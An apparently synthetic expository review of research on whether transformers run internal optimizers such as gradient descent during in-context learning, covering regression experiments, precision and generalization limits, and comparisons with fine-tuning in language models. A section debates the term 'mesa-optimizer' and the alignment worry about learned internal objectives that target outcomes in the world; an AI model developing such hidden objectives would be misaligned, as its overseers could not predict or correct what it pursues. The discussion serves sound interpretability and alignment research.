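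The transformer's output matched the log-likelihood ratio mainly in how it ordered the queries. The rank correlation was 0.98, but the ordinary correlation was only 0.60. In the first task, the network was 78.3 percent accurate and the oracle 84.6 percent. Chaudhry and Gadkari interpret this gap as a sign that the network only approximates the test. But the oracle has the true $\mu$ and $k$, which the network must estimate from a few examples, so even an ideal Bayesian learner would do somewhat worse than the oracle. The results for shifts much larger than those in training are better evidence of approximation, because the correlation with the log-likelihood ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.57. Chaudhry and Gadkari also note that their evidence about the network's internal mechanism is correlational.

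### The dispute over the word "optimizer"

Researchers who agree about what a network computes may still disagree about whether to call it an optimizer. *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a forum post about work by von Oswald and colleagues, contains an early version of this dispute. A commenter called davidad described the results as "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Another, nostalgebraist, objected that the term is vacuous unless the system can adapt to a change of objective. Otherwise every program is an optimizer, because one can always choose a function that is maximized by whatever the program does. Armstrong and Mindermann use the same construction when they assign a reward of one to every action the agent takes.

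The objection is that a linear attention layer, although it takes gradient steps on squared error, contains no general procedure for gradient descent that could be given another loss. The layer computes one fixed function, which happens to be the gradient step for squared error. Hubinger's definition also requires an explicitly represented objective, and nothing in the layer computes the sum of squared errors. But a program written to run gradient descent on one particular loss doesn't have to compute that loss either, since it needs only the gradient.

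One could reply that the stricter definition leaves unclear how much flexibility it requires. For example, a prompt might switch a network between squared, absolute and maximum error, or a researcher might do so by changing one internal parameter. There may be no sharp boundary between retargeting an optimizer and replacing it. The networks of Deora and colleagues are an intermediate case, because the prompt determines which of two least-squares solutions they approximate, but training has fixed the options.

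In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, a researcher could switch the inner objective from squared error to absolute error by replacing each residual with its sign when the layer forms its values, while leaving the stored residuals alone. This would work because the gradient of squared error weights each input by its residual, while the gradient of absolute error uses only the residual's sign. On the labels 0, 0 and 9, small steps would then keep the prediction close to 0 instead of moving it toward 3. No prompt can make this change. Trained networks with other internal representations may have no such convenient place to intervene.

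If a language model's prompt determines what the model should optimize, a mechanism with one fixed loss can't fully explain how the model learns from that prompt. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* asks which internal models a GPT model would train, on which losses, and how the GPT model would work out the loss from a natural-language prompt.

Other replies concern what the label implies. Much of the worry about mesa-optimizers concerns systems that choose actions by evaluating their consequences in the world. The networks in these experiments only fit a model to the data in their prompt, and most functions they could minimize this way are harmless. Defenders of the term answer that an optimizer need not pursue outcomes in the world, since the base optimizer doesn't and is still called an optimizer. On this view, the experiments are evidence against the claim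 that training would never favour internal optimization, but they leave open whether it would favour objectives about the world. An internal optimizer that maximizes a reward would be closer to the systems that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind.

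## Whether the internal optimizer works outside its training distribution

Researchers can test a trained network like any other solver, whether or not it counts as an optimizer. Numerical analysts expect a solver to be precise and general. A precise solver can reduce its error until only the computer's rounding errors remain, and a general one works on every problem that meets its stated conditions. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) found that transformers trained on least squares met neither standard.

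### Where the error stops falling

Liu and colleagues trained standard softmax transformers with up to 64 layers on problems that each had 20 examples, five unknown weights and no noise, and compared their errors with those of gradient descent. At first, extra layers reduced the error faster than extra gradient steps did, as Fu and colleagues had found. The gains then shrank, and networks with 32 and 64 layers had nearly the same error. The transformers' best mean squared error was about $10^{-8}$, while gradient descent reached machine precision, almost a million times lower.

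The experiments used 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven decimal digits, so rounding alone causes a squared error of about $10^{-14}$. The best transformers reached a squared error of $10^{-8}$, or a typical error of $10^{-4}$, which means they got about four digits right for answers of around one.

A lack of layers can't explain this. Even with a condition number of 25, which Liu and colleagues used in a second experiment, 42 gradient steps with Chebyshev step sizes would shrink every error by a factor of ten million. A 64-layer network that took one such step per layer would have 22 layers left over.

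Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, found a similar gap in 12-layer networks like those of Garg and colleagues. Once a prompt contained enough examples to determine the answer, least squares had an error several orders of magnitude lower than the transformer's. Tripling the training length made no appreciable difference. But an iterative solver with only twelve layers may not reach the exact answer, so this gap is weaker evidence against an internal optimizer than an error that stays the same when the number of layers doubles.

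### Why softmax attention can't multiply exactly

Liu and colleagues traced part of the problem to multiplication. They broke gradient descent and Newton's method down into copying numbers between positions, applying linear maps, and multiplying numbers entry by entry, then trained small transformers on each operation separately. Two layers were enough to reach an error of $10^{-8}$ for copying and linear maps. For multiplication, eight layers reached only $10^{-6}$, and adding heads or width helped little.

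They also prove that a single softmax attention head can't square its inputs exactly. Softmax attention returns a weighted average of the values, which can't be larger than the largest value, and the values are linear in the tokens. So if every number in the input becomes ten times larger, the output grows about tenfold at most, while the squares grow a hundredfold. Stacking layers doesn't help, because the outputs of ReLU feedforward layers and layer normalization also grow at most linearly.

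A transformer can still approximate products over a limited range. For example, two heads whose scores have opposite signs approximate linear attention when the scores are small. Making the scores smaller improves the approximation, but it also shrinks the useful signal relative to the rounding errors.

Linear attention and BaseConv don't have this limitation. BaseConv is a type of layer that multiplies two processed copies of its input entry by entry, after one copy has passed through a convolution, which mixes information from different positions. Liu and colleagues call such designs polynomial architectures. When they set BaseConv's weights by hand to carry out gradient descent, the error fell to about $10^{-13}$, and rounding errors hardly accumulated over 100 layers. But when they trained BaseConv in the usual way, it did no better than a transformer.

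### What the high-precision networks learned

They therefore made the task easier by having a three-layer network take a problem and a current estimate of the weights, and output the gradient rather than an answer. Standard training still stopped too early, because each training step uses only a small random batch of problems. Once the loss is tiny, the differences between batches outweigh the direction they share.

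Liu and colleagues measured this effect with the cosine similarity between gradients of different batches. Their training recipe lowers the learning rate while the similarity is high and raises it when the similarity is low. It also averages the optimizer's updates over time, which alone reduced the final error by a factor of up to 100,000. With this recipe, both BaseConv and linear attention learned to compute a gradient with a mean squared error of about $10^{-13}$.

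To solve a whole problem, an ordinary program multiplied the network's output by a step size, subtracted the result from the estimate and ran the network again. Repeating this until the estimate converged gave a squared error between $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-13}$. The researchers supplied the algorithm, the step size and the loop, and the networks learned only the formula for the gradient, so they are not internal optimizers of the kind that training on prediction might produce.

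The loop also has an advantage over a stack of layers because every run of the network starts from the original examples, so later steps can correct earlier errors. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, each layer overwrites the labels with residuals, and later layers process any error in a residual as if it were part of the label. This may be one reason depth alone doesn't lead to machine precision.

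Liu and colleagues also trained networks to carry out several gradient steps at once, and managed up to four with an error of $10^{-10}$. Training deeper networks stably required layer normalization, which made the error more than a thousand times larger for small numbers of steps. Networks trained only to predict answers did not reach machine precision.

### Targets ten times larger

To test generality, Liu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer and then multiplied the true weights by ten, which scaled the labels by the same factor. The inputs kept the same curvatures. The transformer's squared error rose by a factor of $10^8$.

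When gradient descent starts from zero, its estimates are linear in the labels. Multiplying the labels by ten therefore multiplies every estimate and error by ten, so the squared error rises by a factor of only 100 and the error relative to the size of the answer doesn't change. The same is true of momentum with fixed settings, Newton–Schulz iteration and ridge regression with a fixed penalty. The result therefore rules out all of these methods as descriptions of what the transformer computes on the larger targets.

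Failure outside the training range doesn't rule out every internal optimizer. Vladymyrov and colleagues found linear transformers that adjust their step size to the size of the labels, which helps them estimate the noise. Such a rule is not linear in the labels, and it can work well in the training range but fail outside it.

The iterated BaseConv network had a generalization error 10,000 times smaller than the transformer's. The linear attention network did about as badly as the transformer, and its estimates eventually diverged. This happened even though its architecture can represent the gradient exactly and its training error was just as low. Polynomial degree may be part of the reason. One linear attention layer computes a polynomial of degree three, so three layers can reach degree 27. If training leaves a tiny unwanted term of that degree, making its inputs ten times larger can multiply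 it by $10^{27}$. A BaseConv layer multiplies only two factors, so three layers reach degree eight.

### Changes that a single layer tolerates

A prompt can differ from the training prompts in ways other than having larger targets. Zhang and colleagues worked out the effects of several such differences on a single linear attention layer. Their trained layer takes the preconditioned gradient step described by Ahn and colleagues. Training on prompts with $N$ examples fixes the preconditioner, and the $M$ examples in the current prompt determine the gradient. When $N$ and $M$ are both large, the layer responds to these differences as follows.

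| Change | Prediction |
|---|---|
| New true weights of any size | Correct |
| Noise in the labels | Correct, because the noise averages out |
| Labels that are not linear in the inputs | That of the best linear model |
| A query unlike the examples | Correct |
| All example inputs and the query $c$ times as large | $c^2$ times the correct answer |

The last row is a simple case of a new input covariance, like the swapped variances that made the layer's learned preconditioner overshoot. Doubling the inputs quadruples the curvature but leaves the preconditioner unchanged, so the prediction is four times too large. Garg and colleagues found that their much larger softmax transformers also failed on rescaled inputs. Rescaling doesn't affect least squares, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that these networks don't run it. But gradient descent with a fixed step size is also sensitive to input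 scale, so this test doesn't rule it out. Changing the size of the labels is a better test for gradient descent.

Longer prompts help only up to a point. Apart from factors that depend on the dimension and the covariance, the layer's squared error exceeds that of the best linear model by at most about

$$\frac{1}{M} + \frac{1}{N^2} .$$

The second term doesn't shrink as the current prompt gets longer, because the stored step stays too short. For the best layer trained on prompts of 40 examples in 20 dimensions, even a prompt with infinitely many examples only reduces the error from 0.34 to 0.12, where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

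In larger networks, long prompts can cause a different failure. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on prompts with 40, 70 or 100 examples and found that the error jumped when a prompt exceeded the training length. They suspect the positional encodings, learned vectors that mark each position, because the vectors for positions that never occur in training keep their random initial values. If they are right, the update rule isn't causing the failure.

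Hill and colleagues trained a transformer on noisy labels and tested it on noiseless ones. Its accuracy was similar to that of ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and worse than that of a transformer trained without noise. Averaging over more examples reduces the effect of noise in a prompt, but a network that learned to shrink its predictions during training may keep shrinking them when there is no noise.

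### Directions that training never covered

Hill and colleagues also tested a more drastic change in the inputs. They trained a 12-layer transformer only on inputs from a random ten-dimensional subspace of the 20-dimensional input space, then tested it on inputs from the ten perpendicular directions and from the full space. Least squares solves all of these problems in the same way, but the transformer's error rose sharply in the new directions. When inputs mixed familiar and unfamiliar directions, the error increased gradually with the unfamiliar share.

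In a companion experiment, the inputs covered all 20 directions, but the true weights came from a ten-dimensional subspace. The network again did well on weights from that subspace and badly on weights perpendicular to it. Hill and colleagues conclude that neither least squares nor gradient descent can explain how transformers generalize.

The experiments rule out the textbook versions, which treat all directions alike, but an internal optimizer with a learned preconditioner would fail in the same way. If all training inputs come from ten of twenty directions, the parts of the preconditioner that affect only the other ten never influence the training loss. Training therefore leaves those parts at their random initial values, and the layer takes an arbitrary step in those directions, even though it can still take a good gradient step on every prompt from the training distribution.

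When the training weights come from a ten-dimensional subspace, the best strategy in training is to ignore the other directions, because ten examples are then enough to determine the answer instead of 20. The transformers seem to have learned to do this. In networks trained with weights from 5, 10 or 15 dimensions, the error levelled off once the number of examples reached the dimension of the subspace. The error of a Bayesian predictor with a prior restricted to the subspace would level off at the same point, and that predictor would also fail on weights outside the subspace.

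Hill and colleagues then looked for a way to recognize unfamiliar prompts from the network's activations. For each prompt, they collected the activation vectors just before the final readout and computed their singular vectors, which are the directions in which the activations vary most. On familiar prompts, the first two directions were nearly the same for every prompt and accounted for most of the variation. On unfamiliar prompts, the variation spread over more directions, and these changed from prompt to prompt. They call the stable pair of directions a spectral signature.

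A simple detector can use the signature by measuring how closely a prompt's first two directions match the usual ones and checking whether the result lies in a region that should contain 95 percent of familiar prompts. About 94 percent of familiar prompts fell inside this region, compared with only 19 percent of unfamiliar ones. For a network trained on all 20 directions, more than 90 percent of both kinds of prompt fell inside, as expected.

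The signature also has some connection to the prediction. When Hill and colleagues removed everything except the two directions from the activations, the predictions hardly changed. A closer match with the usual directions also went with a lower loss (correlation −0.56). However, they pooled familiar and unfamiliar prompts, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between the two groups. Researchers can use the signature to detect an unfamiliar prompt, but not to determine which algorithm fails or why.

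### How varied the training tasks must be

If networks fail on inputs that training didn't cover, more varied training should help. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning* (2023) varied the number of distinct weight vectors in training, while keeping the total number of prompts fixed, to measure how much variety a transformer needs to solve new regression problems.

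With up to about 64 vectors, the transformer behaved like a Bayesian predictor that averages the training vectors, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. This is the best strategy in training, but on a new problem it can return only a mixture of the training vectors. With many more vectors, the transformer could solve new problems. In smaller versions of the network, this change happened at about $2^{11.5}$, or roughly 2,900, vectors. Above this number, training went much as it would with an unlimited number of vectors, and training four times as long hardly changed the learning curves.

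Above the threshold, the transformer solves new problems because it differs from the predictor with the lowest possible training loss. A transformer that minimized the loss perfectly would rely on the stored vectors, no matter how many there were.

The kind of variety matters as well as the amount. Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems*, studied problems in which each label is a vector, $y_i = B x_i$, and the matrix $B$ differs between prompts. In long prompts, their linear attention layer predicts

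$$P B\, \Sigma\, Q\, x_{\text{query}} ,$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are learned matrices. Cole and colleagues call a training distribution diverse relative to a new one if every choice of $P$ and $Q$ that is optimal in training is also optimal on the new distribution. They show that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for the layer to handle the change.

Suppose every training matrix $B$ is diagonal. The layer can use any invertible diagonal matrix $D$ as $P$ and choose $Q$ so that $\Sigma Q = D^{-1}$. Diagonal matrices commute, so $D B D^{-1} = B$, and the training loss is zero. If a new $B$ has entries off the diagonal, the same layer multiplies the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ by $d_i/d_j$. Training on more diagonal matrices wouldn't fix this, but adding a few suitable non-diagonal ones would. In ordinary regression the label is a single number, so $P$ is also a number and the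 ambiguity can't arise. This helps explain why the layer of Zhang and colleagues works for any true weight vector.

Training on varied prompts can't help if the network can't represent a general solution. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the variance of each input direction changes from prompt to prompt, following an exponential distribution with mean one. Even with unlimited examples in training and use, the best single linear layer predicts only a third of the correct answer on average. Its squared error is a third of what always answering zero would give.

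Their larger GPT-2-style networks did better. Those trained with equal variances handled these varied prompts but failed when the variances were four or nine times larger. Training on varied variances improved results on the larger variances, but these networks still didn't match least squares at nine times the training scale. Hill and colleagues found a similar benefit when they trained a network on inputs at one, two and three times the usual scale. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) also reports that training with variances drawn between zero and two helped transformers handle new input distributions.

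### Many layers with no training error

In a deep network, several very different solvers can fit the training prompts perfectly. Gatmiry and colleagues studied this in linear transformers that leave their inputs unchanged. In the simplest case, each layer takes a gradient step of its own size, and a step of size $1/c$ completely removes the error in directions with curvature $c$. If the training prompts contain only a few curvatures, a separate layer can remove the error for each one, which brings the training loss to zero. The table shows three five-layer networks for training prompts with curvatures of 1 and 10.

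| Step sizes | Error left at curvature 1 | At curvature 10 | At curvature 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps of 1, one of 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 480 times the original |
| One step of 1, four of 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 times |
| Five steps of 2/11 | 0.37 times | 0.37 times | 0.02 times |

Two of these networks solve every training prompt exactly, but at a curvature of 8, one makes the error 480 times larger and the other nearly removes it. The network with equal steps leaves some error on the training prompts, but it reduces the error at every curvature from 1 to 10.

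Gatmiry and colleagues prove that for some training distributions, a global minimum of the training loss blows up in this way. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new prompts have curvatures in the gap, the average loss of a network with $L$ layers is at least proportional to $\varepsilon\, 9^{L-1}$. So even when nearly all prompts are of the old kind, the few others can still dominate the average. They prove only that such a minimum exists, not that training will find it. Other minima may be harmless, like the second network in the table.

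A looped transformer lacks this freedom because its layers share weights. It must use the same step in every loop, so a step too long for the largest curvature would make the error grow each time. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that if training includes enough prompts with nearly the largest curvature in every direction, the best looped transformer also works on other distributions whose curvatures stay within the training range. The guarantee excludes a band at the top of that range, and the band narrows as the number of loops increases.

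Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained networks on two, five or nine different input variances between 1 and 8, and then shifted the variances by up to 0.5. The looped networks were more robust in every case, especially with only two training variances. With more training variances, they became perfectly robust. On familiar prompts, sharing weights again reduced accuracy only slightly.

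### More repetitions than training needs

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, found that extra repetitions can improve a solver even when its training loss is already zero. In their main example, one linear attention layer updates its estimate $w$ of the true weights $w^*$ a total of $k$ times, starting from zero. Training prompts are infinitely long, and their inputs have variance $\gamma_1$ or $\gamma_2$ in every direction. For inputs with variance $\gamma$, the update at the training optimum has the form

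$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\gamma\,(\omega w - w^*) ,$$

where training sets the numbers $\eta$ and $\omega$. With $\omega = 1$, this is ordinary gradient descent. After $k$ updates the estimate is

$$w = \frac{1 - (1 - \eta \omega \gamma)^k}{\omega}\; w^* .$$

Let $a$ be the average of the two training variances and $b$ half their difference. With $\eta\omega = 1/a$ and an even number of updates, the term $(1 - \eta\omega\gamma)^k$ equals $(b/a)^k$ for both variances. Gradient descent would stop short of the answer by exactly this fraction. The trained layer corrects for it by using

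$$\omega = 1 - (b/a)^k ,$$

which makes the final estimate exactly right in training. At other variances, gradient descent would stop short by a different fraction, so the correction is wrong. With more updates there is less to correct, and $\omega$ approaches one.

The table shows the squared error per dimension, calculated from the formulas of Xue and colleagues for training variances of 1 and 3. Errors are scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

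| Updates $k$ | $\omega$ | Variance 1 or 3 | Variance 0.5 | Variance 2 | Variance 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.073 | 0.0044 | 28 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0 | 0.0093 | 0.000015 | 660 |

Eight updates reduce the error at a variance of 2 by a factor of more than 7,000, although the training loss alone gives no reason to use more than two. Their theorem covers variances between zero and $\gamma_1 + \gamma_2$, which is 4 here and is also the stability limit of gradient descent with the learned step size. Above this limit, for example at a variance of 5, extra updates make the error much worse. Training with more repetitions makes the layer behave more like gradient descent, including in the conditions under which gradient descent fails.

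The proof assumes infinite prompts, an even number of updates and a restricted family of weights, but a similar pattern appeared in a looped transformer on a very different task. The network had to make four jumps back through a sequence of symbols, each time to the symbol that came right after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one. Xue and colleagues trained it only on sequences in which the positions visited added up to an even number. Accuracy on new sequences of this kind was nearly perfect with about two loops, but on sequences with an odd sum it kept rising until about 44 loops.

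They give a second possible explanation for such gains. A network may contain both a shortcut that fits the training data and a general procedure that needs many repetitions to become accurate. If training penalizes the shortcut more strongly, extra repetitions let the general procedure take over. They note that some shortcuts could escape this penalty, in which case more repetitions might not help.

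### Stored settings in learned optimizers

Learned optimizers can have the same weakness, because they also store settings that suited their training tasks. The optimizers of Maheswaranathan and colleagues beat Adam on the tasks they were trained for, which doesn't show that they would work on others. The one that behaved like well-tuned momentum is a case where the limits can be calculated. With learning rate $\eta$ and momentum $\beta$, momentum is stable only in directions whose curvature satisfies

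$$\eta c < 2(1 + \beta) .$$

With the best $\eta$ and $\beta$ for curvatures between $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$, this limit is $c_{\min} + c_{\max}$. Plain gradient descent with its best fixed step size has the same limit. An optimizer tuned for curvatures from 1 to 9 therefore diverges above 10 with or without momentum, although momentum makes it converge faster within the tuned range.

Multiplying a loss by 100 also multiplies its gradients and curvatures by 100, which can make a stored learning rate far too large. An optimizer that measures the current problem can avoid this. RMSProp's steps stay about the same size, and some of the learned optimizers adapted in a similar way. Their response to large gradients also flattens, which limits the size of each step and prevents runaway growth, although the parameters may still jump back and forth across the minimum.

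## Evidence from pretrained language models

Nearly all the networks discussed so far were trained on regression problems or simulated sequences, so training directly rewarded them for fitting a model to each prompt. Language models learn to predict text, little of which looks like a list of regression examples. Most of the evidence about them comes from comparing in-context learning with fine-tuning, which means further training the model's weights on the examples in the prompt. The two are only weakly similar, and some of the similarity also appears in untrained networks.

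### In-context learning compared with fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, proposed that a GPT model in effect fine-tunes itself on the examples in its prompt. Their argument starts from linear attention. If the example tokens have keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, the layer's output for a query $q$ is

$$\Big( W_0 + \sum_i v_i k_i^{\mathsf T} \Big)\, q ,$$

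where $W_0 q$ is the output without the examples. A gradient step on a linear layer also adds a sum of products to a weight matrix, with an error signal $e_i$ in place of each value and an input $x_i$ in place of each key. Dai and colleagues therefore call the values "meta-gradients".

This resemblance shows little by itself, because every linear attention layer has this form, even one with random weights. The sum is a gradient step on a prediction loss only if the values are prediction errors, which the derivation does not guarantee. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, they are errors because each value contains the example's label or residual. The derivation also leaves out the softmax.

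Dai and colleagues tested two pretrained GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification tasks, most of them about sentiment. Each prompt contained up to 32 examples, selected for good validation accuracy. They also fine-tuned each model on the same examples in the same order, using a single pass of stochastic gradient descent that changed only the key and value matrices. They then compared the fine-tuned models with the prompted ones in four ways.

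| Measure, averaged over six tasks | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that in-context learning also made | 86% | 89% | none |
| Cosine between the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Cosine between attention scores within the query | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the example tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random attention |

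A correction here is a query that the model gets wrong without examples but right with examples in the prompt or after fine-tuning. The first measure is high, but it counts only the share of fine-tuning's corrections that prompting also makes, not the reverse. On SST2, one of the sentiment tasks, the smaller model's accuracy was 70.5 percent without examples, 73.9 percent after fine-tuning and 92.7 percent with examples in the prompt. A method that gets 92.7 percent right will make most of the corrections that a weaker method makes, however it works. Fine-tuning also did not reproduce most of the improvement from the prompt.

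The other three measures are well above their baselines but far from one. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that random changes are a poor baseline for the second measure. A random change usually makes a model worse, whereas in-context learning and fine-tuning both improve it, so they may resemble each other more than either resembles a random change. On the third measure, the larger model's score on SST2 was 0.687 both before and after fine-tuning, so in that case fine-tuning did not bring the attention scores closer to those of in-context learning.

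Dai and colleagues also designed an attention layer with momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past values to the output. In models with 350 million parameters, the layer raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9 to 54.7 percent. They take this as further support for their account, but also note that the extra term favours recent tokens, which was already known to help language models.

### Better baselines and a layer-by-layer variant

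Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found problems in two of the measures. For the second measure, Dai and colleagues had scaled the attention outputs to length one before subtracting them. Suppose the output without examples is $z$, and the two methods add unrelated random vectors $r$ and $r'$, each $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as $z$. Both new outputs are then about twice as long as $z$, and after scaling, the two changes point along

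$$r - z \qquad \text{and} \qquad r' - z .$$

The shared $-z$ gives them a cosine of $1/4$, although the added vectors are unrelated. This cosine is higher than either of the averages Dai and colleagues reported. Without the scaling, the average similarity fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

The third measure compared the attention scores themselves, most of which may be the same with or without learning. When Deutch and colleagues compared the changes in the scores instead, the average cosine similarity was 0.267.

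They also introduced a better baseline, an untrained network with random weights, which can't have learned an internal optimizer. On the five tasks they report, the unscaled similarity of attention outputs averaged about 0.09 for both the trained and untrained networks. The similarity of changes in attention scores averaged 0.22 for the trained network and 0.15 for the untrained one, although the untrained network scored slightly higher on two of the five tasks. Only the similarity of attention scores therefore provides any evidence of a learned optimizer, and that evidence is weak.

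Fine-tuning and in-context learning also differ in how information flows. Backpropagation changes an early layer's weights using gradients from all the later layers, but in a forward pass, an early layer can't use anything that later layers compute. Deutch and colleagues call this restriction layer causality and designed a variant of gradient descent that satisfies it. The variant applies the model's final normalization and output matrix directly to each layer's output to predict the next token, then updates only that layer using the cross-entropy of the prediction.

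The variant raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.102 to 0.167, and that of changes in attention scores from 0.267 to 0.336. Neither measure rose for news classification. Both averages remain low, and Deutch and colleagues caution that some of the gain may come from the variant's larger updates.

All of these experiments concern gradient descent on the language model's own weights, which Deutch and colleagues call the strong correspondence. The regression studies found gradient steps on a much smaller, temporary linear model in the activations. A language model could run such a small optimizer without behaving like a fine-tuned copy of itself, so evidence against the strong correspondence does not rule this out.

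### The order of the examples

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) based their main objection on the order of the examples. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradients of all the examples, so their order has no effect. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from the AGNews dataset in ten different orders and measured the standard deviation of its output probabilities. The outputs varied more than those of models fine-tuned on the same examples, whether with full-batch gradient descent or with stochastic gradient descent and Adam, whose results can depend on order.

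Deutch and colleagues reply that applying gradient descent to one example at a time removes the objection, and that Dai and colleagues had done exactly this. Their reply answers the theoretical argument but doesn't explain why LLaMA-7B was more sensitive than stochastic gradient descent. Step size might. Suppose two examples have quadratic losses with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ at the starting point and curvature matrices $H_1$ and $H_2$. Taking one step on each, in the two possible orders, gives weights that differ by

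$$\eta^2\,( H_2\, g_1 - H_1\, g_2 ) .$$

Halving the step size $\eta$ divides this difference by four, so order can strongly affect an optimizer with large steps but has almost no effect on one with small steps. The experiment therefore can't rule out every sequential optimizer.

The architecture also causes order effects. In GPT and LLaMA models, a token can attend only to earlier tokens. If such a model stored a residual at each example, that residual could reflect only that example and earlier ones. Sensitivity to order therefore rules out an exact match with full-batch gradient descent, but it is consistent with an internal optimizer that works from left to right.

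### Hand-built weights and trained weights

Shen and colleagues also compared the weights of real models with those that von Oswald and colleagues had constructed by hand. At LLaMA's dimensions, the constructed key and query matrices would be more than 99.99 percent zeros, and the value matrix would be about 75 percent zeros. LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries close to zero.

But this difference may only reflect the choice of coordinates. If an orthogonal matrix $R$ rotates every token and the layer's weights are rotated to match, the layer performs the same calculation with dense matrices. There is no particular reason to expect training to arrive at the coordinates in which the construction is sparse. A fairer comparison would use properties that rotation leaves unchanged, such as singular values.

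They also object that it is unclear how a model with fixed weights would adjust the construction's gradient multiplier, $\eta/N$, to the number of examples $N$. Softmax attention could adjust it, since its weights add up to one and so shrink as examples are added. Their other objection is that the in-context accuracy of GPT-J, an older language model, changed little on AGNews over a stretch of training in which its weights kept changing. This shows that no single set of weights is necessary, but many different sets could still implement the same algorithm.

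In their last experiments, they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one to eight examples for 200 passes, changing either all the weights or only the value matrix of one layer. For each query, they compared the fine-tuned model's ten most likely next tokens with those from in-context learning. The overlap was smaller than that between two in-context runs with the examples in different orders. However, most pairs of checkpoints from different fine-tuning runs also had little overlap, so a small overlap might appear even between two runs of gradient descent.

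LLaMA-7B classified 42 percent of AGNews queries correctly after fine-tuning on eight examples, compared with 69 percent after 512. In-context learning roughly matched the 512-example result with far fewer examples. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model recognizes the task from the prompt and then uses what it already knows. They also acknowledge that the hypothesis they tested, that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent for any pretrained model and any well-defined task, may be too strong.

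### Context rewritten as a change in weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove an exact relation between context and weights that also holds for softmax attention. Consider an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is $W$. For a given query, let $a$ be the attention output without the context and $a'$ the output with it. In the simplest case, without residual connections, removing the context and changing $W$ by

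$$\Delta W = \frac{W (a' - a)\, a^{\mathsf T}}{\|a\|^2}$$

leaves the block's output unchanged, because

$$(W + \Delta W)\, a = W a + W (a' - a) = W a' .$$

For example, if $W$ is the identity, $a = (1, 0)$ and $a' = (1, 1)$, then $\Delta W$ is zero except for a 1 in the lower left corner, and $W + \Delta W$ turns $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 1)$. In general $\Delta W$ has rank one, so it changes $W$'s response to only one direction of input. Of all the changes to $W$ that produce the output $W a'$ from the input $a$, $\Delta W$ has the smallest sum of squared entries. With residual connections, the change also includes a vector added to the output. In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, the original and rewritten calculations agreed to about $10^{-6}$.

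If the context grows by one token at a time, the equivalent weights change step by step, $W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i$. Dherin and colleagues write each change as a gradient step of size $h$ on the loss

$$L_i(W) = -\frac{1}{h} \operatorname{trace}(G_i^{\mathsf T} W) .$$

The gradient of this loss is $-G_i/h$ for every $W$, so the step is always $G_i$. As they point out, one can rewrite any sequence of additive changes this way.

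The rewriting therefore doesn't show that the network minimizes anything. Unless $G_i$ is zero, $L_i$ has no minimum, because moving further along $G_i$ always lowers it. The loss is also different for every token, and one can write it down only after calculating the step. The formula requires nothing of the update, so it works equally well for an untrained network that receives random words. The argument of Shoji and colleagues, which turns updates into preconditioned gradient steps, at least requires each update to lower a given loss.

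Dherin and colleagues give two reasons to think the changes can still amount to learning, though neither comes from a model trained on text. With linear attention and suitable weights, the combined change is one gradient step on squared error, as in earlier constructions. In a transformer trained on regression, the changes pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning the MLP on the same examples, and the test loss fell similarly.

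They also found that the changes shrink smoothly as examples accumulate in a transformer, but not when a recurrent layer replaces attention. This could happen without a converging solver, because softmax attention computes an average, and adding one item to an average of $n$ similar items changes it by roughly $1/n$ of the difference between the new item and the average.

A more useful test is to look for a single weight change that can replace the context for every query. $\Delta W$ depends on the query, but if a model had fitted parameters to its context, one set of parameters should work for all queries. Dherin and colleagues looked for such a fixed change in a one-layer regression transformer by fitting a single matrix to the changes for up to 100 queries. The matrix replaced the context better on new queries as they used more queries to fit it. The same experiment on a language model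 could show whether it compresses its examples into something like fitted parameters, but not how it finds those parameters.

### Task vectors and function induction

The Alignment Forum post asks whether a GPT model would run gradient descent for every prompt or only for some, and why next-word prediction would favour doing so. A prompt that lists countries and their capitals doesn't seem to need an optimizer, because the examples only show the model which familiar question to answer.

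Function vectors, also called task vectors, are a mechanism suited to prompts that contain examples. Certain attention heads compress the examples into a vector that makes the model perform the task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these heads with induction heads across several language models, according to *When Context Sticks* (2026). In larger models, few-shot learning depended mainly on the function-vector heads, and induction heads may be their precursors during training.

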